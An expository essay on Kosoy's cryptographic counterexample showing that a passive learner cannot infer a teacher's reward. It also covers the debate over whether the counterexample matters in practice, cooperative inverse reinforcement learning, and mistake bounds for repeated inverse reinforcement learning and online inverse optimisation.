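The disclosed parity equals $\alpha$ when $\beta = 1$ and $1 - \alpha$ when $\beta = 0$. Because $\beta$ is a fair coin, the disclosed parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever $\alpha$ is. A learner therefore can't infer $\alpha$ from the disclosed parities alone, however many it records.

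The undisclosed parity always equals $1 - \alpha$. When the parities differ, the teacher discloses the string with parity $\alpha$ and withholds the other. When they are equal, both are $1 - \alpha$. A learner that could compute this bit in one episode would know the teacher's reward function.

To do so, the learner has to predict $t \cdot x$ from $t$ and a scrambled $x$, which is the Goldreich-Levin problem. Each episode in effect contains an encrypted copy of $1 - \alpha$. *Lecture 12* of the same course (Kalai, 2025) describes a standard scheme for encrypting a single bit $m$, which sends the scrambled $x$, a random $t$, and the sum of $m$ and $t \cdot x$ modulo 2. The Gamemaster sends only the first two parts and picks $t$ so that $t \cdot x$ modulo 2 equals the message.

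### Why the teacher has to play at random

With $r_1$ alone, the teacher has many equally good strategies, and some of them reveal $\alpha$. For example, if she always discloses the first string when the parities are equal, she discloses the second string only when it has parity $\alpha$ and the first does not. The learner can then wait for an episode in which she discloses the second string and compute its parity. A quarter of all episodes are like this, so the learner finds $\alpha$ within ten episodes about 94% of the time.

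Reusing strings reveals just as much. If the teacher picks 101 and 011 every time, the learner soon sees both and can then compute the undisclosed parity in any episode. A teacher who wanted to help could also signal on purpose, for example by choosing $x_1$ so that the first bit of $y_1$ equals $\alpha$. None of this lowers her reward under $r_1$.

The other two reward terms put a price on such patterns:

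$$r_2 = -\mathbf{1}[s \cdot y_1y_2 = g], \qquad r_3 = -\bigl(1 - \mathbf{1}[t_i \cdot x = \alpha]\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}[i = h].$$

The formula for $r_2$ joins $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one string of length $2n$, and the Adversary bets on the parity of some of its bits. The string $s$ marks which bits, and $g$ is the bet. If $y_1 = 110$, $y_2 = 001$ and $s = 100001$, the parity covers the first and last bits of 110001 and equals 0, so the teacher loses 1 if $g = 0$. An Adversary that expects the first bit of $y_1$ to equal $\alpha$ sets $s = 100000$ and $g = \alpha$, and wins every time. It can also beat a teacher who reuses her strings, because it sees the public keys before it bets and can scramble the strings itself.

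A teacher who picks $x_1$ and $x_2$ uniformly at random loses only half of these bets. Since $e$ is a permutation, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are then also uniformly random, and so is the parity of any nonempty selection of their bits. The construction has to require that the selection be nonempty, which the post doesn't do. If the Adversary could set $s$ to all zeros, the parity would always be 0, and the Adversary would win every bet with $g = 0$.

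The term $r_3$ does the same for the choice between two equally bad strings. It applies only when the disclosed string lacks parity $\alpha$, and it subtracts 1 from the teacher's reward if the Adversary correctly guessed which string she would disclose. If she always discloses the first string when neither has parity $\alpha$, the Adversary sets $h = 1$ and she loses 1 each time. If she tosses a coin instead, she loses 1/2 on average. When one of the strings has parity $\alpha$, she can avoid the penalty by disclosing it, so $r_3$ doesn't interfere with the choice that earns the bonus.

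Her expected reward per episode is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The last term is $1/4$ because the parities are equal in half the episodes and the Adversary guesses correctly in half of those. On average, an episode with different parities is worth $2 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$ to her, and one with equal parities is worth $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$.

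In equilibrium the Adversary also plays at random, since a teacher could exploit any pattern in its bets. Kosoy states that no polynomial-time observer can then tell the teacher's optimal polynomial-time strategies apart. She suggests turning this into an ordinary single-agent environment by treating the Adversary as a fixed program that either has the teacher's source code or learns the teacher's habits from earlier episodes.

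Even without the Adversary, the game has an optimal teacher that plays at random, and a passive learner can learn nothing useful from that teacher. Adding the Adversary extends this result to every optimal teacher that runs in polynomial time.

### From a successful learner to a broken permutation

Kosoy states without proof that all messages look completely random to the learner regardless of $\alpha$. The Goldreich-Levin theorem covers only one parity of one scrambled string, while the learner sees many complete episodes with the same $\alpha$. Standard results can supply the missing steps. The argument below is a reconstruction, not Kosoy's own.

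Suppose a learner watches 1,000 episodes and then guesses $\alpha$ correctly 60% of the time. It must answer "1" 20 percentage points more often when $\alpha = 1$ than when $\alpha = 0$. We want to use this learner to predict a hard-core bit.

We first construct a series of 1,001 recordings, each with 1,000 episodes. In the first recording, every episode comes from a teacher with $\alpha = 0$. Each later recording replaces one more of these with an episode from a teacher with $\alpha = 1$, until all have been replaced. The learner's chance of answering "1" rises by 0.2 from the first recording to the last, an average of 0.0002 per step. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. In *Lecture 9* of a University of Toronto course, Tang (2023) uses it to show that a public-key scheme secure for one message is also secure for many.

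Suppose an attacker receives a public key $b$, a scrambled string $y$ and a random string $t$, and wants to predict the parity of $t$ with the unknown $x$. The attacker picks one of the 1,000 steps at random and fakes the corresponding recording. The attacker can easily fake every episode except the one that changes at that step, by generating both key pairs, choosing $\alpha$ and simulating every party.

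In the remaining episode, the attacker makes up the disclosed string, its keys and its $t$, and uses $b$, $y$ and the given $t$ for the undisclosed string. The disclosed parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of $\alpha$, so the attacker can produce a convincing disclosure without knowing $\alpha$. The result is a genuine episode with $\alpha = 1$ if $t \cdot x = 0$, and with $\alpha = 0$ if $t \cdot x = 1$. The Adversary's messages are random in equilibrium, so the attacker can make those up too.

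The attacker then runs the learner on the recording and predicts that $t \cdot x = 0$ if the learner answers "1", and that $t \cdot x = 1$ otherwise. This prediction is right with probability $\tfrac12 + 0.0001$. By Trevisan's bound, the attacker can then recover a random scrambled string with probability at least $0.0001/4$, or 1 in 40,000.

Even a success rate of one in 40,000 is too high for a trapdoor permutation to be secure if it persists as $n$ grows, because every polynomial-time method's success rate must eventually fall below any fixed fraction. The learner's advantage must therefore become negligible too. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the reduction only divides the advantage by the number of episodes. If the learner's advantage were not negligible, dividing it by any polynomial number of episodes would still leave the attacker with a non-negligible edge.

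### When the learner takes over

A hidden bit harms the learner only if the learner later needs it. In the post, the learner eventually takes the teacher's place, and Kosoy compares this learner with a "Lazy Student" that ignores the teacher and acts on its initial beliefs. She states that no polynomial-time learner does significantly better than the Lazy Student.

But once the learner is playing, it chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it can compute both parities. If the parities are equal, they both equal $1 - \alpha$, and the learner knows the teacher's reward function from then on. In the three-bit example, a learner that has chosen 101 and 011 receives $t_1 = 010$ and $t_2 = 100$, finds that both parities are 0, and concludes that $\alpha = 1$. Under the current rules, the parities are equal in half of all episodes.

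So the learner loses little by not having learned from the teacher, although watching her is still worth nothing. An episode with equal parities is worth the same to everyone, because neither string has parity $\alpha$. In an episode with different parities, an informed player expects $3/2$. An uninformed player has to guess which string to disclose. It expects $3/2$ if it guesses right and $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$ if it guesses wrong, for an average of $3/4$. On average, the learner plays one episode with different parities before its first with equal parities, so its total expected loss is $3/4$, even if it plays forever. The Lazy Student can learn $\alpha$ in the same way if it is allowed to update its beliefs while it plays.

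The loss continues only if the environment's behavior depends on who is playing. Kosoy introduces this variant to deal with learners that alternate control with the teacher. When the learner is in control, the Gamemaster sets $\beta = 1$, so one string always has parity 0 and the other parity 1, whatever $\alpha$ is. The learner therefore finds out nothing by playing. When the teacher is in control, the Gamemaster tosses the coin as before, and the learner finds out nothing by watching.

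The learner now expects $3/4$ in every episode, while an informed player would expect $3/2$. Over 1,000 episodes it loses about 750. Handing control back to the teacher in between doesn't help, as long as the environment notices each switch. (If the learner can switch without the environment noticing, the argument no longer applies, which is the basis of the positive results on delegation.)

The learner's $3/4$ equals the teacher's average per episode while it watched her, and each of the three reward terms has the same average for both. The learner has therefore matched her past performance, which is what Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature totals aims for. But the teacher had no chance of the bonus in half of her episodes, while the learner gets the bonus only half the time even though it is always available.

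### What the counterexample proves

If trapdoor permutations exist, there is an environment with two possible reward functions that hides the true one from any polynomial-time learner that only watches. After watching a polynomial number of episodes, such a learner guesses the true reward function with probability at most $\tfrac12$ plus a negligible amount. This holds even though the environment, both reward functions and the teacher's optimal strategy all run in polynomial time. If the environment's behavior also depends on who is in control, as in the variant above, the learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes it plays.

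The reward is hidden only from learners with limited computing time. A learner with unlimited time could scramble candidate strings until it found the undisclosed $y$, compute its parity, and read off $\alpha$ from a single episode. In the three-bit example, this takes at most eight attempts. With 100 bits it could take $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows and doesn't give a length at which learning becomes infeasible. The reduction gives little guidance either, because using a predictor with an edge of 0.0001 to recover a string multiplies the running time by about $10^{16}$.

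The result also depends on the teacher keeping one string private. In the binary search by Amin and colleagues, a demonstration shows the teacher's whole policy from every state. Here the undisclosed string is part of the teacher's situation, so a learner that saw her whole situation and what she did in it would know $\alpha$ after one episode. The learner could copy the teacher in the house with the study and the kitchen, but it can't here because her choice in step 5 depends on two strings and it has seen only one of them.

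The cryptographic assumption can be weakened. Kosoy thinks that the scrambling doesn't have to be a permutation, since this matters only for the Adversary's bets on $y_1$ and $y_2$. If public-key cryptography is impossible but one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to undo, with no private key), she says that a similar result still holds with an environment that needs a lot of computation. This makes sense because, without a private key, the Gamemaster would have to unscramble the teacher's strings by brute force. The environment would then be more powerful than the learner, which makes the result less surprising. If even one-way functions don't exist, the counterexample fails, but it doesn't follow that some polynomial-time learner does well in every polynomial-time environment. Kosoy doesn't see how to prove that such a learner would exist, and thinks it unlikely.

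Finally, the teacher in this game maximises her own reward and does not try to teach. The penalties discourage signalling but don't prevent it. To reveal $\alpha$ through the first bit of $y_1$, she gives up at most an extra $1/2$ in one episode. In the variant where the learner never finds out $\alpha$ by itself, each episode it plays without knowing $\alpha$ loses $3/4$. A single signal is therefore worth the lost reward if she cares enough about those later episodes and the learner understands the code. Kosoy concedes this but doubts that signalling is a good basis for learning what people want, because a fallible human would have to watch the learner and adapt the signals to it.

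## Does the cryptographic counterexample matter outside its own construction?

Ordinary environments don't generate key pairs or reward people for disclosing strings, so Kosoy's game may be irrelevant to them. Readers raised this doubt in the comments under *IRL is hard* in 2016, and Kosoy answered in some detail.

### An environment that hates you

One commenter wanted the Adversary removed, arguing that it is no surprise that a hostile environment can hurt an agent, for instance by preventing it from learning. Kosoy replied that this isn't obvious, because learning algorithms for other problems cope with hostile environments by randomising.

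Suppose an opponent knows a gambler's method and decides each day which of two slot machines pays 1 and which pays 0. If the gambler's choice is predictable, the opponent makes the other machine pay, and the gambler never earns anything. If the gambler chooses by tossing a coin, he earns 1/2 a day on average, whatever the opponent does.

An environment can defeat a learner that only watches so completely because the learner, unlike the gambler, has no actions to randomise. Kosoy therefore proposed letting the learner randomly switch control between itself and the teacher without the environment noticing. She claimed in the comments that some algorithm then achieves a non-trivial bound on average regret in any environment.

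"Hates you" also doesn't quite describe the game, because the Adversary works against the teacher and the Gamemaster follows the same rules whichever algorithm is watching. But the commenter has a point about the size of the loss, because it keeps growing only in the variant that singles out the learner, where the Gamemaster changes the rules whenever the learner is in control.

### Asking the teacher

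The same commenter suggested that the learner could ask the teacher to set her next choice of string, $i$, to "α−1", which would sacrifice one episode's reward for perfect information. (Since $i$ is 1 or 2 and $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, the formula should be $\alpha + 1$.) The commenter concluded that the counterexample works only if the environment both severely punishes any departure from ideal behaviour and prevents communication.

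A teacher who agrees to the request loses little. She discloses a string without checking its parity, so she misses half the bonuses she could have had. Her expected reward for that episode falls from 3/4 to 3/8 if the Adversary guesses at random, and to 0 if the Adversary anticipates the signal. She therefore loses at most 3/4, the same amount an uninformed learner loses in every episode of the harsher variant. The reward stays hidden because of the assumption that she has no stake in what the learner does later.

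Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this assumption. They define a game in which the teacher and the learner act in the same world and both receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ is the action of the teacher (a human in their paper), $a^R$ is the action of the learner (a robot), and $\theta$ describes what the teacher wants. Only the teacher knows $\theta$. The learner starts with a probability for each possible value, and each player sees what the other does. Because the learner's mistakes now lower the teacher's reward too, she has a reason to teach, and the learner has a reason to pay attention.

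In one of their examples, the teacher and the learner make office supplies. The teacher first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each, and the learner then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the teacher and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the learner, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A learner that assumes she is simply making what she values most infers that she prefers staples but can't tell by how much. If it considers all such preferences equally likely, it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the learner concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

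Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the learner's best response to a teacher who acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a teacher is in general not doing the best she can, even if the learner expects her to act that way. In their navigation example, a robot that watched an expert go straight to the best spot on a map learned little beyond where that spot was. A demonstration that passed through both high-reward areas gave it a better estimate of the whole reward function.

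In Kosoy's game, a cooperative teacher would simply signal $\alpha$ in the first episode. In the comments, Kosoy objected that people can't formalise their preferences, so they can't communicate them to an AI system. She instead wants a method that relies on what their behaviour reveals.

This objection is strong against the request to set $i$ to $\alpha + 1$, which assumes that the teacher can look up $\alpha$ and put it in a formula, but it is weaker against teaching by example. The person making paperclips doesn't need to know that $\theta$ is 0.49, only that two staples would give the wrong impression. Even in the cryptographic game, the teacher can help without stating what she wants, by using the string she has just disclosed for both $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the next episode. The learner can check this by scrambling the string, and it then computes the parity that she would normally have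 kept secret. She loses at most an extra 1/2 by doing this. But she has to understand what the learner is missing, so Kosoy's doubt about fallible teachers still applies.

The cooperative model also assumes that the players agree on a lot in advance. Its optimal pair of policies is the best they can do if they coordinate perfectly before the teacher finds out $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to deal with failures of coordination. They show that the learner can base its behaviour on only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. This makes the best pair of policies exponentially easier to compute than in cooperative games where each player may have many secrets, though the simplified problem can still be very hard. The proof requires $\theta$ to be the teacher's only secret, but Kosoy's teacher also keeps the string secret, so the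 result doesn't cover her game.

### Do hard problems turn up by themselves?

Another commenter agreed that learning methods need guarantees in realistic environments, but denied that the counterexample exposes a flaw in inverse reinforcement learning. The commenter thought that learning someone's complicated, unstated preferences was very different from cracking a code, and that computational hardness blocks people in practice only when somebody has deliberately made a problem hard, as in cryptography.

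The commenter's evidence was SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. SAT is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, yet SAT solvers are useful every day. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is also NP-hard, and people who need a route are happy with one that is nearly the shortest.

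NP-hardness describes only the worst case, not the instances that come up in practice, as the newsletter post *NP-hard does not mean easy* points out. The post was written after a reader claimed that good solvers had "basically solved" such problems. A reader's comment on the blog post *Rethinking Hueristica* (2024) lists several features that help explain when solvers succeed or fail. One is a backdoor, a small set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy to solve once they are assigned values. A formula with 10,000 variables and a known backdoor of 20 requires at most $2^{20}$ easy checks, or about a million, instead of $2^{10000}$.

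Kosoy strongly disagreed that hardness is rare in practice. She wrote that a box that quickly solved arbitrary SAT instances would almost fully automate electronic and mechanical design, fully automate theorem proving, solve protein folding and make it trivial to train complex neural networks. In her view, people's inability to do all this showed how often computational complexity is an obstacle.

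Two of these examples have since become better evidence for the other side. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, now predicts the structures of a great many proteins. Engineers routinely train networks far larger than those of 2016, even though Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-node network is NP-hard in the worst case. Neither advance needed a fast method for SAT. But the success of solvers partly reflects selection, because people keep using them for the problems where they work. If we write the task of recovering Kosoy's undisclosed string as a SAT formula, solvers fail on it at realistic key lengths.

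She also doubted that approximate answers would be good enough. For some problems, even approximation is NP-hard. One example is satisfying as many clauses as possible in a formula where each clause has three different variables and fails for just one of the eight ways to set them. Random guessing satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad's theorem, which is also about the worst case, shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more, even when some assignment satisfies every clause, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

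Her other reason was the fragility of value, the thesis that a small error in a description of human values could lead to a catastrophe. Whether it does depends on what "small" means. If the learner's estimate of the reward is off by at most $\delta$ in every state, the best plan for that estimate loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2, when a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10, so errors of this kind are harmless. An estimate that is accurate in nearly all states but badly wrong in a few is much more dangerous, because a learner looking for high rewards may head for the states whose reward it has overestimated.

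### Hard on average

The strongest part of Kosoy's reply is her argument that hard instances don't have to be contrived. She cites a theorem by Impagliazzo and Levin that if cryptography is possible, some NP-complete problems (the hardest of those with quickly checkable solutions) are hard even for instances drawn from an almost uniform distribution. She concludes that a problem "has to be special in order to avoid" hard instances. This matters because if SAT were hard only for a few contrived formulas, an ordinary environment would be unlikely to contain one.

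The theorem shows that such problems and distributions exist, but not that random instances of a given problem are hard. Deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network, so that no two linked points match, is NP-complete. But a random network of 100 points, where each pair has an even chance of being linked, contains on average about 61,000 groups of four points that are all linked to one another. A single such group rules out three colours, so for nearly every such network the answer is "no" and is easy to find. The difficulty of random SAT formulas also varies. With three variables per clause, they are easy when there are few clauses for each variable, and typically hardest for solvers when there are a little over four. Finding out whether a natural environment is hard therefore requires looking at the distribution of instances that occurs in nature, which the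 theorem doesn't describe.

Even a problem that is hard on average may not hide a reward. Suppose a random formula hangs on the study wall, and the teacher would rather be in the kitchen if the formula has a solution and in the study if it doesn't. If the formula is too hard for every polynomial-time method, it is too hard for her as well, so she has to choose without the answer, and a learner that copies her does just as well. The environment hides something that matters only if the teacher can act on an answer that the learner can't compute. Kosoy's teacher can because she picks her strings before she scrambles them, so she already knows the solution.

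Setting hard puzzles with known solutions requires a one-way function, and nobody has shown that average-case hardness alone is enough to build one. Kosoy assumes that cryptography is possible, so she can use one-way functions in her argument. We don't know how often something in an ordinary environment uses one to separate what a person wants from what her behaviour shows. People do have private knowledge, and a bidder at an auction conceals how much she would pay. But most of what she conceals is missing from the recordings of her behaviour, so a faster computer wouldn't help the learner find it.

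### Which environments should a guarantee cover?

Kosoy asked her critics to define a natural class of environments that excludes adversarial ones but is still rich enough to be realistic. In particular, the class should allow other agents about as complex as the learner. She argued that such a definition should be possible if adversarial environments really are a separate kind.

This condition makes the task difficult. An ordinary laptop can do everything the Gamemaster does, which is generate keys, unscramble strings and toss coins. If a class includes every agent with a laptop's abilities, it includes the Gamemaster. Excluding it therefore requires restricting what the other agents want or how they behave, and nobody in the exchange proposed such a restriction.

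A commenter rejected the demand itself, arguing that many "no free lunch" theorems, such as those proving that no agent can be intelligent in all environments, cause problems in practice only when the environment behaves like a smarter opponent targeting that particular agent. Kosoy replied that such a theorem rules out one particular guarantee, and that the right response is to look for another by changing the setting or the class of environments.

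Kosoy's result is stronger than those theorems in one way. In a typical no-free-lunch argument, the environment is chosen to make a particular learner do badly, and a different learner might do well there. Kosoy gives a single environment that defeats all polynomial-time learners that only observe.

An average-case guarantee can hold despite the counterexample, even with the bad environments included in the class, provided they are unlikely enough. If their total probability is one in a thousand, they add at most 0.001 to an average regret measured from 0 to 1. But one in a thousand may be far too low an estimate if the learner ends up working among agents who have reasons to conceal things.

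Kosoy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the bad environment is exceptional, "given that we are in the AI safety business". That is reasonable for someone who wants to certify that a system will learn what people want, since the certificate has to cover the environment where the system will run. It is less reasonable for deciding what most environments are like, because a claim that typical environments defeat learners that only watch would also need evidence.

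She doesn't claim to have that evidence. She says her intuition is that the counterexample is "maximally bad" rather than "exceptionally bad". She expects a learner in a typical complex environment to extract some of the important information about the reward but miss a significant part of the rest. She invites readers to prove her wrong.

Part of this claim is clearly true for reasons unrelated to cryptography, as the bedroom's reward in the house example shows. It is harder to establish that computational limits hide more of the reward from a learner whose data would otherwise be sufficient. The only examples of this in the exchange were designed for the purpose, and "typical" has no exact meaning without a probability for each environment.

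### Cryptography elsewhere in learning theory

Using cryptography to prove that learning is hard long predates Kosoy's post. Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time method for learning certain simple rules, such as Boolean formulas or small threshold circuits (a basic type of neural network), from labelled examples could break RSA. Their argument works because anyone with a public key can produce the examples. With the toy key (33, 3), we scramble 4 into 31 and label 31 "even", then scramble 5 into 26 and label 26 "odd". If a learner could use such a list to label new scrambled numbers correctly, it would be reading secret messages. It can't have gained this ability from the list, because any attacker could have written the list too.

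A short adaptation, which Kearns and Valiant didn't make, turns this into a problem about rewards. Suppose the sign in the study shows a new encrypted number each day. The teacher has the private key and prefers the kitchen if the original number is odd and the study if it is even. A learner that watches her for a year gets 365 labelled examples that it could have made by itself. With a realistic key, it can't predict her next choice noticeably better than a coin toss. The learner's losses continue even though there is no Adversary and the environment behaves the same way whoever is in control.

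This example is simpler than Kosoy's, but it has a vast number of possible reward functions, one for each private key, and the learner can't compute the true one without the key. Kosoy's game has only two, and the learner can compute both, so her result shows that reward inference can be infeasible even with the fewest possible candidates.

The example also shows that a hardness proof may reveal little about practice. Kearns and Valiant's theorem covers small threshold circuits, which are a type of neural network, yet people have trained neural networks successfully for decades. The networks that fit real data evidently don't resemble RSA decryption. Human preferences may not either, and the critics who commented on Kosoy's post could fairly cite the success of neural networks as their best precedent.

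More recent work tries to avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can already do what works in practice. In 2024, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi assumed that the learner can do ordinary prediction from labelled examples, which tends to work. They studied reinforcement learning in environments where the learner sees complex observations, such as camera images, that depend on a small hidden state. They constructed environments of this type in which exploring is provably harder than the corresponding prediction problem, under an assumption about noisy parities. Finding a secret string $x$ from many parities $t \cdot x$ is easy if they are all correct, because it only requires solving linear equations. If a fixed fraction of the parities are wrong, no polynomial-time method is known.

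In 2025, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues studied imitation by a learner whose available policies don't include the teacher's. With unlimited computing time, such a learner can keep its error within a constant factor of the best available policy's error, however long the task is. They proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time learner can do this for one simple family of models.

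Kearns and Valiant's learner predicts labels, the 2024 learner explores, and the 2025 learner copies behaviour, so none of these results is about inferring a reward function. A comparable result for inverse reinforcement learning would show that a learner that can already predict the teacher well in familiar situations still can't feasibly infer the teacher's reward from those predictions. Kosoy's game doesn't have this form, because the teacher's choices look random to the learner from the start.

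## Can a learner do well when an adversary chooses the tasks?

Kosoy's passive learner fails partly because nobody tells it what it should have done. A learner that acts and receives corrections does much better. Even if an adversary picks every task, this learner makes only a limited number of serious mistakes, however many tasks it faces, though it may never learn the teacher's reward function.

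Amin and colleagues proved this for a problem they call repeated inverse reinforcement learning. In each round, an opponent picks an environment and a task reward $R$ and shows both to the learner, which proposes a policy. The teacher judges the policy by the sum of $R$ and her own reward $\theta$, and accepts it if it falls short of her best policy by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the learner has made a mistake, and the teacher shows it what she would have done. In one of their examples, a car earns a task reward for parallel parking. A learner that considers only this reward might park neatly but box in the cars on either side, and the teacher would then demonstrate a more considerate way to park.

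The teacher has to check every proposal, but she only needs to notice when one is bad, not measure how bad it is. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall she doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is fair when the result is in plain view, as with a badly parked car, but less convincing when the harm appears much later or somewhere she isn't looking.

### Cutting through the middle

Take the house with a study and a kitchen, and suppose the learner knows that the gap between the two rooms' rewards lies between $-1$ and 1. The true gap is 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.1. (Losses in this setting are averages per step.) The learner's first guess is the middle of the range, 0. The opponent offers 0.3 per step for work in the study, so the learner stays there. The teacher would have gone to the kitchen, which is worth 0.6 to her, so the learner has lost 0.3 and made a mistake. Her correction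 rules out every gap below 0. (It also rules out gaps between 0 and 0.3, but the algorithm doesn't use this.)

The range is now 0 to 1 and the new guess is 0.5. To fool the learner again, the opponent would have to offer a wage between 0.5 and 0.6, but the loss would then be less than 0.1, too little to count as a mistake. For other true gaps the opponent can cause more mistakes, but never more than four. Each mistake halves the range, so after four the guess is within 0.0625 of the true gap.

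With more rooms, the learner has $d$ unknown numbers, one for each state except the reference state. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, that contains the true reward. The centre $c$ is its current guess, and it proposes the best policy for $c + R$. Suppose this turns out to be a mistake. Let $x$ be the vector of time shares under the learner's policy and $x^*$ the vector under the teacher's. Then

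$$(\theta + R)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad (c + R)\cdot(x^* - x) \le 0.$$

The first inequality holds because the learner made a mistake, and the second because its policy was the best one for its guess. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the task reward:

$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon.$$

The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a flat cut through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. Keeping the exact shape would mean storing one more face after every mistake, whereas an ellipsoid always needs just a centre and a matrix. But the new ellipsoid includes some candidates that the learner had already ruled out, so each mistake is only guaranteed to shrink the volume to $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ of what it was. For $d = 10$, that is a reduction of about 4.4%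 instead of half.

The shrinking has to stop somewhere. A cut removes a candidate $\theta'$ only if $(\theta' - c)\cdot(x^* - x) < 0$, and it follows that $(\theta - \theta')\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon$. The entries of $x^* - x$ have absolute values that add up to at most 2, so $\theta'$ must differ from the truth by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in at least one state. Candidates closer than that always survive. Amin and colleagues show that the survivors fill at least a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$ (a quarter rather than a half, because the true reward may sit in a corner of the range). The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt d$. Comparing the two volumes gives the limit on the number of mistakes $M$:

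$$M \le 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 1,065, whether the opponent sets a million tasks or a billion. It doesn't depend on the number of policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving example, it doesn't depend on the number of states either, because $d$ is then the number of features.

An opponent can always force some mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on their number by drawing the true reward at random and having the opponent test one state at a time. The opponent sets the task reward so that, given everything the learner could have worked out, staying and leaving are equally likely to be right. Any learner then errs about half the time, and each answer halves the range of possible rewards for that state. A pass through all the states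 causes about $d/2$ mistakes, and the opponent can make roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ passes before the errors are too small to count. When the learner chose the tasks, it could test every state in the same demonstration, so it needed only seven demonstrations.

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in their proof guarantee only that the opponent can force five mistakes, far below the upper limit of 1,065. Much of the gap comes from redrawing the ellipsoid. If the learner kept the exact set of remaining candidates and guessed its centre of gravity, each mistake would remove at least 37% of the volume, by Grünbaum's 1960 theorem. The same argument would then limit the learner to 80 mistakes, but centres of gravity are much harder to compute.

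### Mistakes can stop before the learner knows the reward

An opponent can keep the learner from identifying the reward by not setting the tasks it would still get wrong. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the learner err, its guess is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward in every state. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that point. An opponent could cause three mistakes, set easy tasks for ten years and then cause a fourth. The teacher can't safely stop checking, because the bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen.

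So far, the teacher has responded to a mistake with a full account of how she would divide her time among the states. Amin and colleagues also give a version in which the learner and the teacher show only single runs. The total reward of one run depends partly on luck, so the teacher can't judge a policy by it. Instead, she objects when an action is worse than her best action in that state by more than $\varepsilon$, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. She then demonstrates a run from the state where the learner went wrong.

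She doesn't go back to the beginning, partly because her own run might never reach the state where the problem arose. The other reason is that a run containing an error isn't typical. For example, a gambler can waste his winnings only after a lucky streak, so a run in which he wastes them may still earn more than a careful player's average.

A single demonstration is a noisy sample of what the teacher would do, so the learner averages a batch of corrections before making each cut. With high probability, the number of mistakes is at most of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by at least 100. With full demonstrations, the same change raises the bound for $d = 10$ only from 1,065 to 1,571.

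### A teacher who answers every time

In a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimisation, the teacher shows her choice in every round. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a medical resident who learns from an attending physician. Each patient comes with a set of possible treatments, and each treatment is a vector of $d$ attributes, such as benefit, side effects and cost. The resident recommends a treatment and then sees which one the attending chooses, but not how she weighs the attributes or how much worse his recommendation was. An adversary picks each set of treatments and may look at everything that has happened so far.

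The attending picks the treatment $x^*$ with the largest $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is her hidden vector of weights. If the resident recommends $\hat x$, he falls short by $\theta\cdot(x^* - \hat x)$, and his regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all patients. By convention, $\theta$ and all the treatment vectors have length at most 1, so the shortfall on one patient is at most 2.

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider started this line of work in 2017 with a simple method, summarised in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025). The learner keeps an estimate $\hat\theta$, recommends the best option according to it, and then shifts it by a small multiple of $x^* - \hat x$. Suppose the resident recommends a drug with benefit 0.8 and side effects 0.5, and the attending prefers one with benefit 0.6 and side effects 0.1. Then $x^* - \hat x = (-0.2, -0.4)$,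 so the resident lowers his weight on benefit a little and his weight on side effects by twice as much. The standard theory of gradient descent guarantees that the sum of $(\hat\theta - \theta)\cdot(\hat x - x^*)$ over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. The regret is at most this sum, because $\hat x$ is at least as good as $x^*$ under $\hat\theta$.

Under a $\sqrt T$ bound, the average shortfall per patient goes to zero, but the total can keep growing. In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues lowered the bound to $d\log T$ by guessing the centre of gravity of the remaining candidates, which takes longer to compute as constraints accumulate. They also found a bound that doesn't depend on $T$ but grows exponentially with $d\log d$. Sakaue and colleagues reached $d\log T$ with a method whose computation per round doesn't increase over time.

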